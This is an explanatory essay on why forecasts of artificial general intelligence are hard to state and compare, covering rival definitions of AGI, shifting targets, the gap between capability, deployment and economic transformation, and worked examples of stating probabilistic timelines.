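# Why it is hard to say how far off AGI is: defining the goal, shifting targets and stating uncertainty

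## What a forecast of advanced AI has to say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on which people, which tasks and at what cost, and so imply quite different dates. Transformative AI is a related term defined by effects instead of skills, and means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or the industrial revolution did. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published many estimates of when one or the other will arrive. A forecaster's view of when AI will reach a stated milestone is usually called a *timeline*, and someone with "short timelines" expects it soon. A timeline is properly a spread of probability over many years, though in conversation people often reduce it to a single year.

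People use timelines to make decisions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, mentions officials who set national policy, investors, and laboratory heads who plan research. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of a series that governments started at a 2023 summit, says that governments can entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, and can leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. For individuals, the question is often whether a slow project will produce results in time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, estimates that a book needs about five years from first plan to real influence. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years,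 so the book would probably have its influence first. The same calculation applies to a doctorate or a change of career.

### Four parts

Suppose someone says in November 2026 that AGI is five years away. To act on that forecast or check it later, a listener needs to know four things that it doesn't fully specify: what event the speaker means by AGI, how to tell that it has happened, how likely the speaker thinks different dates are, and what conditions the speaker is assuming.

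A forecast of AGI has to specify the event it predicts, because people use the term differently. One person may mean systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, while another may mean systems that match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. People also differ over which stage they have in mind. Sarma and colleagues separate capability (a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it), deployment (it is in wide use) and transformation (its effects on productivity, jobs or security are measurable). They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi lists further endpoints that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the death of everyone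 and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

A precisely defined event can still be hard to observe. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Companies are unlikely ever to face exactly that choice, so outsiders would have to infer the answer from indirect signs. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that someone could in principle run: train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects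 AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). But passing it might not establish AGI in Hassabis's own sense, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, because a machine might manage the physics and still lack some of the other abilities.

Some published forecasts include no test of whether they came true. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI for this prediction. The omission is odd because Benaich grades his old predictions. Of last year's ten, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, on the principle that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. Nobody can apply that principle to "AGI 2027", because it states no conditions.

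Then there is the probability. "Five years" might be the speaker's date for even odds, or the single likeliest year, or just the earliest date that would not come as a surprise. A small invented example shows the difference. A forecaster gives these chances that AGI, on some fixed definition, will have arrived:

| By the end of | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it has arrived | 10% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

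A percentile is the date by which the forecaster's probability of AGI reaches a given percentage. Here the 10th percentile is 2028 and the 90th is 2060. The median, or 50th percentile, is 2035, so the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. That leaves a 20% chance that the truth lies outside it, split evenly between AGI arriving by the end of 2028 and AGI arriving after 2060 or never. This forecaster could consistently say both "AGI may well be five years off" and "AGI will probably take longer than five years". In surveys, "median" also refers to the middle answer in a group, with half the respondents below it and half above.

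Real forecasters also give intervals that span decades. In the Forethought essay, Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He also reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is well known for expecting AGI early. That forecast was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord objects to quoting only that median, then four years away, because almost everyone would hear "between 3 and 5 years".

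The conditions of a forecast are the easiest part to leave out. Sarma and colleagues state that their analysis largely assumes investment and technical improvement will continue roughly on their present course. They name several things that could disrupt that course, including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. A war or a halt to research could also disrupt it.

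The newest full forecast shows how much a condition can matter. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the AI Futures Project, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They mean, roughly, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause. If companies took that advice and no such AI arrived in 2027, the forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met.

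Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary questions, about whether something will happen, from conditional ones, about how likely it is if something else happens first. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a forecaster sees a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If the forecaster thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. The forecaster can therefore call such a researcher likely by then only on the condition that nobody deliberately slows development.

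### Where the dates come from

Forecasters have four main ways of estimating when AGI will arrive. In an expert survey, AI researchers give probabilities or years for stated milestones. They know the technology, but none of them has a track record on this question. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, many people enter estimates, which the platform pools and then scores once the answer is known. The platform needs written criteria to settle a question, so its definition of AGI tends to be narrower than the general idea, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes its dates earlier. In trend extrapolation, forecasters measure something over several years and extend the trend. They often use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In a model based on computing power,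 the forecaster estimates how much computation a human-level system would need, often by comparison with the brain, and projects when developers will have it. Estimates for the brain differ by orders of magnitude, so modest changes in the inputs can move the result by decades.

In practice people mix these. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe one way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. They estimate how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at an AGI company, then subtract one, because a factor of one means AI gives no help. They work out how quickly the remainder doubles and extend that trend until it reaches the level an automated coder would provide.

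In an example with invented numbers, engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, so the remainder after subtracting 1 is 0.5. If an automated coder would make them 8 times as fast, the remainder has to grow 14-fold to 7, which is about 3.8 doublings. At six months per doubling, that takes 23 months. If the target is instead 30 times as fast, the same trend needs 5.9 doublings and takes 35 months. Changing the target moves the date by a year even though the data are the same, and nobody can measure the right target yet because no automated coder exists.

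The forecast date also depends on the method, even when one team is forecasting one event. In their November post, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched a recent estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI progress. A simple extrapolation from staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

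### Some forecasts from 2026

Some of the dates compared below come from two large groups of experts. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth survey collected answers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members it questioned in April and May 2026.

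| Forecaster | Event | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029 | Free Press Journal |
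| AI Impacts survey, September 2026 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 | Portfolio |
| LEAP experts, June 2026 | AI outdoes top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 | Lee |

Hassabis gives no probability for his range. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, so his range may not be purely an estimate.

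Definitions don't explain the whole spread. The first row does describe a narrower achievement than the others, but the last two rows don't fit that explanation. Doing "every task" more cheaply than people do seems harder than doing 90% of non-physical work at up to five times the cost, yet the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the harder target eight years earlier. Different people answered differently worded questions in different years, and some of the gap may be disagreement about AI itself.

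The November forecast has already drawn criticism. It relied mainly on a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so the estimate is a rough basis for a date. thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends suggest. On the other side, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the last 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at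 predicting geopolitical events) and AI experts had mostly expected too little progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. The experts' and superforecasters' underestimates are some reason to take early dates seriously, but they don't resolve Naam's doubt about whether success on benchmarks carries over to ordinary work.

### Three difficulties

Three problems make it hard to say how far off AGI is, and they call for different remedies. One is that people who use the term "AGI" may be predicting different events. A clearer definition can remove that part of their disagreement.

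The targets and the evidence also shift while forecasters are at work. Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of the METR report. The standard for success can move as well. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that existing systems already count as AGI, though he would set the bar somewhat higher. A definition helps only if people keep it fixed, and a forecast needs to include the date it was made as well as the predicted arrival date.

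The remaining uncertainty is about the world, and it is difficult to express. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Better wording won't make them agree, but they can still state how much probability they give to early, middling and late dates, and how far they trust those probabilities. A forecast of "AGI in five years" includes neither.

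## Definitions of AGI and the different dates they imply

People have meant different things by AGI since the term first appeared. In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, Mark Gubrud used it for systems that could serve in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The book's definition included the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) gives both definitions. Gubrud's was mainly about machines standing in for people, while the book's put more weight on learning, so a machine could meet one well before the other.

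### The main definitions

The best-known definition based on work is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, lists it alongside a looser definition that OpenAI uses elsewhere, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The charter doesn't say how to measure "most". Suppose, with invented figures, that AI can do all office jobs but no others, and that these jobs make up 45% of hours worked but 60% of wages paid. AI can then do most of the work if it is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues uses a similar definition but accepts performance "at or above human level", so a system that only equalled people would count as AGI under that definition but not under OpenAI's charter.

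Other researchers define AGI by mental abilities, regardless of what those abilities are worth in wages. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. It splits ten broad abilities into narrower ones and describes tasks like those in human ability tests, such as saying whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, remembering the gist of a story, or quickly picking the larger of 5.11 and 5.9. Each broad ability is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

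| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

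The total score rose by 30 points in about two years and would reach 100% around 2028 at that pace. This trend doesn't show when systems will gain the ability that is furthest behind, storing long-term memories, because the score for it was zero both times. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

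*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies a stricter average, the geometric mean, to the same results. An ordinary average adds the scores, so a strong subject makes up for a weak one. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, so a single very low score lowers the result sharply. In general knowledge, GPT-4 got full marks in four subjects and zero in the fifth, culture, which gave it an ordinary average of 80 out of 100 and a geometric mean of 6.3. GPT-5, with half marks in culture, got 90 and 87.1. The choice of average alone can therefore determine whether a model looks close to AGI.

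No model newer than GPT-5 seems to have an official score. In August 2026 the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex the following February. The 57% is a 2025 model's score, so it doesn't measure the state of AI in late 2026.

*Levels of AGI*, first presented in 2023 by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a series of levels rather than a single threshold. It rates how well a system performs and, separately, how wide a range of tasks it can handle. It placed the leading language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a later level, "Competent AGI", matches what most people had previously meant by the term. A forecast based on a graded definition therefore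 has to specify a level as well as a year.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since proposed a more exact way to compare AI systems with people. They list ten faculties of their own, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). They would give the same tests to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate what share of the adults the system beats on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests, because they say a score of 100% represents mastery of every tested area, not merely a college degree.

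The AI researcher François Chollet defines AGI as "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data", which makes the test how efficiently a system learns rather than what it can already do. Suppose two systems get the same mark in a law exam, but one trained on a million past papers and the other read a single textbook. By Chollet's standard the textbook reader is more intelligent, even though an employer might see no difference. A system that learned very quickly but knew little would do well by Chollet's definition but fail OpenAI's until somebody trained it.

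Some forecasters focus on AI research because automating it could lead to much more capable AI. Hendrycks and colleagues use "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out the whole of AI research and development, and produce markedly better AI, without human input. Sarma and colleagues describe a slightly easier version, in which AI automates "all or nearly all" of the process. The AI Futures Project's "superhuman AI researcher" is a similar milestone. Such a system would need no skill at nursing or contract law, so it could come before AGI on most other definitions. It might also bring those later dates closer by speeding up the research they depend on.

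Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that brings about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, rather than by comparison with human ability. Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy proposed this definition in 2016. Forecasters often measure such a change as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. If the world economy grows by about 3% a year, that would mean 30%, and output would double every 2.6 years instead of every 23. Another common version of the definition is the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. That could happen years before growth reached 30%, or without growth ever reaching it, so even "transformative AI" covers more than one event.

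### The choices that move the date

Most of these definitions differ in a few ways. The table compares them with the top-expert standard behind Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast in the previous section and with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI Impacts defines it in its surveys.

| Definition | How much AI must do | Human standard | Physical work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than "humans" | Not excluded | None |
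| AGI score of 100% | Everything tested in ten mental abilities | Well-educated adult | Excluded | None |
| Top-expert standard | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best professionals | Excluded | None |
| HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys | Every task | Better than human workers | Not excluded | Cheaper than people |
| Recursive AI | All of AI research and development | No human input needed | Only what the research needs | None |
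| Transformative AI | Enough to change the world | None | Only if the change needs it | None |

The date for AGI can depend heavily on whether the definition includes physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure "the capabilities of the mind". They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people. If robotics turned out to be much harder than expected, Replacement AI would arrive decades later, but the date for their AGI wouldn't change.

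A limit on cost can have a similar effect, though forecasters discuss it less. Suppose an AI can do a piece of work for $6,000 when a person charges $300, and its cost halves every year while its abilities stay the same (all three numbers are invented). With no cost limit, it qualifies today. The expert panel in the previous section's table allowed up to five times the human cost, here $1,500, which the AI would reach in two years. It would take about 4.3 years to become cheaper than the person, as the AI Impacts definition requires.

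Definitions also differ in how much help the system may have. OpenAI's says "highly autonomous", and AI Impacts specifies "unaided machines". Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, because people will use it in that form. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe reliance on an external search tool as a workaround that hides a model's unreliable recall and its lack of lasting memory. The two teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same product's memory.

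Aguilera Briones shows that the same evidence can lead to different verdicts under different definitions of AGI. He or she tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under graded levels, the ten-ability score and Chollet's definition, and the economic definition gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and says that other people would have to repeat the exercise to validate it. The exercise illustrates how much the choice of definition can matter, but it doesn't settle what any particular system has achieved.

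### One name for two definitions

Even a technical-sounding name may not specify the event precisely. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of AI experts when AI would be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which they called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives combined medians of a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

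AI Impacts kept the name HLMI for its surveys but changed the meaning. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first of those surveys, calls the new definition "more demanding". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the 2023 survey's wording, under which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore advantages that come from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

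Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires a machine to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts' definition requires it to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that equalled the typical teacher, accountant and driver but was hopeless at a tenth of professions would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

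Sarma and colleagues conflate the two definitions. In their summary, HLMI means that machines outperform humans at every task. In the definitions chapter they give Müller and Bostrom's wording instead, and in the methods chapter they attach that wording to results from the AI Impacts survey. A reader of the methods chapter would conclude that AI researchers gave even odds of a machine that does most professions at a typical level by 2047, but the survey question was about every task. Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and the human researchers list conflated concepts among the errors they had to correct. This error remained after their review, though it is unclear whether a model introduced it.

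The stricter definition hasn't always produced the later date. In early 2017 Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, ran a survey that reused Müller and Bostrom's looser definition. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* gives his AI experts' median date for a 50% chance of meeting it as 2061. The researchers AI Impacts had surveyed the year before also gave 2061, but for a much stricter definition. Grace and colleagues report that by 2023 the date for the stricter definition had moved to 2047, fourteen years earlier than Walsh's experts had given for the looser one.

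These comparisons mix different people and different years, so they can't isolate the effect of the definition. A consistent forecaster can't predict that the harder milestone will come first, because a machine that does every task better than human workers can also do most professions as well as a typical person. To learn how many years the definition adds, a researcher would have to ask comparable people about both definitions at the same time.

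### Capability, deployment and transformation

Two forecasters can also agree on what a system must be able to do and still give dates for different events. In RAND's example from the previous section, the computer scientist predicts when the first capable system will exist (2030), while the economist predicts when transformation will follow (2045). Both can be right if employment takes at least fifteen years to change measurably after that first system.

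Even the first of these dates can be uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that outsiders may struggle to confirm a new capability, because benchmarks mostly test narrow tasks. A company might also hold back a working system for legal or strategic reasons, which would delay deployment and everything that depends on it.

Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. If companies started to adopt AGI in 2030 and the same lag applied, the gains would appear between 2050 and 2070, later than the economist's 2045. Sarma and colleagues also give reasons to expect a shorter lag this time: software can spread almost instantly over the internet, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and very capable AI might help with its own deployment. User numbers are weak evidence about the last stage, though, because reorganising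 a company around a new tool takes much longer than opening an account.

Two people can make compatible forecasts and still disagree. One way to check is to ask each of them when they expect the other's event. If the computer scientist expects major effects on labour by 2033, the two disagree about how quickly companies will adopt AI, and no definition of AGI will settle that.

Any one capability goes through the stages in order, but the stages don't show which definition of AGI will be met first. AI that falls well short of AGI could still have large effects. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has generated billions in economic value without being generally intelligent. Sarma and colleagues add that AI may become dangerous in areas such as cybersecurity or biology before it meets any definition of AGI. They suggest that safety measures should respond to what systems can do, while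 labour and education policy can follow measured economic effects.

### Why uneven abilities pull the dates apart

Toner thinks the differences between definitions matter more than they used to. AI is *jagged*, meaning far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. GPT-5, for example, had full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. If AI had improved evenly across tasks, a system would have satisfied most of the definitions at roughly the same time. Toner instead expects big gaps between the dates when AI satisfies different definitions, and she would rather people named the specific milestone they have in mind.

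A simple model shows how large the gaps could be. Suppose AGI depends on ten abilities that AI doesn't have yet, and each arrives independently after a random wait that averages 10 years. The waits are exponentially distributed, so a missing ability has the same chance of arriving in the next month however long it has been missing.

With all ten missing, there are ten chances for something to arrive, and the average wait for the first ability is 10/10 = 1 year. Nine are then missing, so the next takes 10/9 ≈ 1.1 years on average, and the one after that 10/8 = 1.25. The waits grow as fewer abilities remain, and the last one takes 10 years by itself. Adding them up gives the expected time to reach any number of abilities:

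- five abilities: 10 × (1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6) ≈ 6.5 years
- nine abilities: 10 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2) ≈ 19.3 years
- all ten: 10 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 29.3 years

Three forecasters who accept this model, and so have identical beliefs about the technology, would still give different dates if they defined AGI differently. Counting from late 2026, the expected date is about 2033 if AGI means at least five of the ten abilities, about 2046 if it means at least nine, and about 2056 if it means all ten. The chance of reaching AGI within ten years is 88% if five abilities are enough, 7% if nine are needed, and 1% if all ten are.

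More than a third of the wait for all ten abilities comes after the ninth is achieved. So someone who uses an "every task" definition can be impressed by almost everything AI does and still expect a long delay because of one or two things it can't do.

The model's result depends heavily on the abilities arriving independently, and they probably don't. More computing power and better training methods tend to improve many abilities together. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten scores in the table rose and three didn't change. If all ten abilities arrived at the same time, the expected wait would be 10 years whether the definition required five, nine or ten of them.

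In a mixture of the two, every ability first requires the same shared advance, which takes 8 years on average, and then an independent step of its own, which takes another 2 years on average. Each ability still takes 10 years on average, but the expected wait is now 9.3 years for five of the ten abilities, 11.9 for nine and 13.9 for all ten. The gap between five and ten shrinks from almost 23 years to less than 5.

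### Evidence that progress is broad

Researchers can measure how far AI's abilities advance together, at least for office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the MIT FutureTech research group, compares two pictures of automation. In a "crashing wave", AI goes abruptly from almost always failing at a narrow set of tasks to almost always succeeding. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually over a wide range of tasks at once.

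The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and turned them into concrete written assignments. 41 language models answered them. People with experience of the work then rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits. They gave over 60,000 ratings in total.

The results look much more like a rising tide, with models improving gradually across many tasks at once. The raters found 60% of the answers good enough to use without changes. When a task took a person ten times as long, the success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points, whereas METR's researchers had found a much steeper drop on software and research tasks. Newer models also improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success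 rate of the leading models rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across types of job, success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair.

This is good evidence against very jagged progress *within* text-based work. It is less relevant to definitions that cover every task, because the researchers left out purely physical work and kept only tasks for which GPT-4 had estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. This selection tends to remove the tasks most likely to hold AI back. The high score for repair, for example, covers only the written part of a repairer's job.

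The choice of human standard also makes a large difference in their data. Only 49.7% of answers were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The researchers project that, if recent progress continues, leading models will by 2030 produce acceptable work 88% to 97% of the time, depending on task length, and better-than-average work 78% to 91% of the time. They treat these figures as an upper bound, since progress could slow.

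Even if AI improves steadily across many tasks, it would succeed at most of them years before it succeeded at nearly all. Mertens and colleagues estimate that AI's failure rate on text tasks halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If it halved every 2.5 years from 30% in the third quarter of 2025, it would fall to 10% in 2029 but wouldn't reach 1% until around the end of 2037. This extends the trend far beyond the data, so neither year is a forecast. But someone who required AI to succeed at 99% of text tasks would get a date eight years later from the same curve than someone who required 90%.

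## Whether a vague goal can be forecast at all

If the same progress can satisfy one definition of AGI years before another, it may seem pointless to forecast AGI at all. The argument for giving up goes like this:

1. AGI has no sharp boundary, so it doesn't arrive at any particular moment.
2. A forecast has to be about an event that happens on some date.
3. Forecasts of AGI therefore have no definite content.

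A commenter on the online post *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* (2025) takes a similar view, arguing that the hypothesis that AGI has arrived is too underspecified to be valid, and so is any probability assigned to it. Most people who use the term would accept that AGI has no sharp boundary. It is much easier to doubt that a forecast needs a dated event.

### Whether anyone can define AGI

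Togelius (2025), who has written a book on AGI, goes further in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* and claims that AGI is undefinable. He tries several definitions. If AGI means a system that can solve every possible problem in a fixed time, it can't exist, because the No Free Lunch theorem implies that no method beats any other on average across all possible problems. If it means being good at the kind of thinking people are good at, someone has to decide whether that includes falling in love, tying shoelaces or making a carbonara.

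The most defensible definition he can find is a system that does a large majority, say 90%, of economically important tasks, excluding those that involve handling physical objects. It would have to match an average professional on quality and be competitive on speed and cost. He objects that technology keeps changing which tasks are important. The printing press replaced monks who copied books by hand, and desktop publishing replaced typesetters. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a similar reason in August 2025 for calling AGI "not a super useful term", as Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI or human level AI is not a super useful term* (2025) reports. He said that one definition refers to a significant amount of the world's work, and that the nature of work is constantly changing.

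Togelius considers two repairs. Someone could fix the list of tasks as it stood in January 2025, but he complains that AGI would then mean something else a year later. Or someone could require the system to do today's tasks and also every task that becomes important afterwards, which would take decades to check. He is right that nobody could use the open-ended version. The fixed list is better than he allows, at least for forecasting. Statisticians measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods, and the comparison stays meaningful even though people's shopping habits change. Similarly, "90% of the desk work that people did in January 2025" remains the same target whatever happens to the economy, though people may lose interest in it.

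He also says that the economic definition, taken literally, implies that humanity has already reached AGI several times. That seems wrong, because no single machine ever did 90% of the work of its day; it took many separate inventions, over centuries. His examples show that no one definition captures everything people mean by AGI, but there are still many definite things to forecast.

### What a forecast needs

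A forecast can have definite content even if the event it predicts has no exact date. Nobody can say exactly when the Middle Ages ended in Europe. Candidates include the fall of Constantinople in 1453, Columbus's first voyage in 1492 and Luther's theses in 1517. But they definitely ended between 1200 and 1700. Someone in 1200 who predicted that they would last at least two more centuries would have been right on any of the three dates.

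A reader commenting on Toby Ord's essay for Forethought suggests dating a vague historical boundary by several criteria (political, technological and cultural) and averaging the years, which gives about 1480 in the reader's example. The three dates above average 1487. An average is convenient, but it leaves out the 64-year gap between the earliest and latest dates, which a listener may need to know.

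Philosophers have a method for vague terms called *supervaluation*. They count a statement as definitely true if it is true under every reasonable precise definition of the term. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a forecaster sees a 45% chance of AGI by 2035 on the loosest reasonable definition and 20% on the strictest. Then the forecaster definitely believes the chance is between 20% and 45%, but no single figure, such as 30%, is definitely their view until they pick a definition. A forecast of AGI therefore has some definite content even though the term is vague, and it has more when the reasonable definitions give similar probabilities.

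### The cloud from a distance and up close

In the Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence (AI far smarter than people in most or all ways) to the clear air above it. From far below, hikers can see the cloud and talk about what it would be like to be inside or above it. As they climb, a faint haze thickens until they can see only 10 metres ahead, then 9, then 8, and there is no single step at which they enter the cloud. The idea of being in the cloud still helped them prepare, because they roped themselves together for the poor visibility and brought cameras for the view from above. The concepts of AGI and superintelligence were likewise more useful for planning from a distance than they are in the haze.

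Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, also calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related meanings. When the term came into use in the early 2000s, it contrasted with narrow systems that could only recognise zip codes or filter spam. AI was then so far from all the meanings that the differences between them hardly mattered. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* makes the same point using a holiday as an example. Travellers who live far from New York can easily agree to buy plane tickets there, but as they get closer they have to settle whether they meant the state or the city, and which Broadway show to see.

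The effect of distance is easy to calculate. Suppose AI meets the strictest reasonable definition five years after it meets the loosest. One forecaster's median estimate for the midpoint of that period is 40 years away, and another's is 4 years away. Each forecaster's uncertainty grows in proportion to the distance, following a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval from half the median to twice the median.

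| | Forecast of 40 years | Forecast of 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median on the loosest definition | 37.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Median on the strictest definition | 42.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Chance of AGI within the forecast time, loosest definition | 55% | 97% |
| Chance of AGI within the forecast time, strictest definition | 46% | 18% |

At 40 years, the choice of definition changes the probability by about nine percentage points, which is small compared with the forecaster's other uncertainties. At four years, it can change the probability from near certainty to less than one in five.

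This result depends on the zone being only five years wide. In the previous section's model of ten abilities that arrive independently, the date for five abilities and the date for all ten were almost 23 years apart. A zone that wide would turn a 40-year forecast into a range of 28.5 to 51.5 years, so being far away would help much less. Vagueness matters most for forecasts that are both near and confident, and less for those that already span a wide range. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI spans almost a century, so another five years of vagueness adds little to it.

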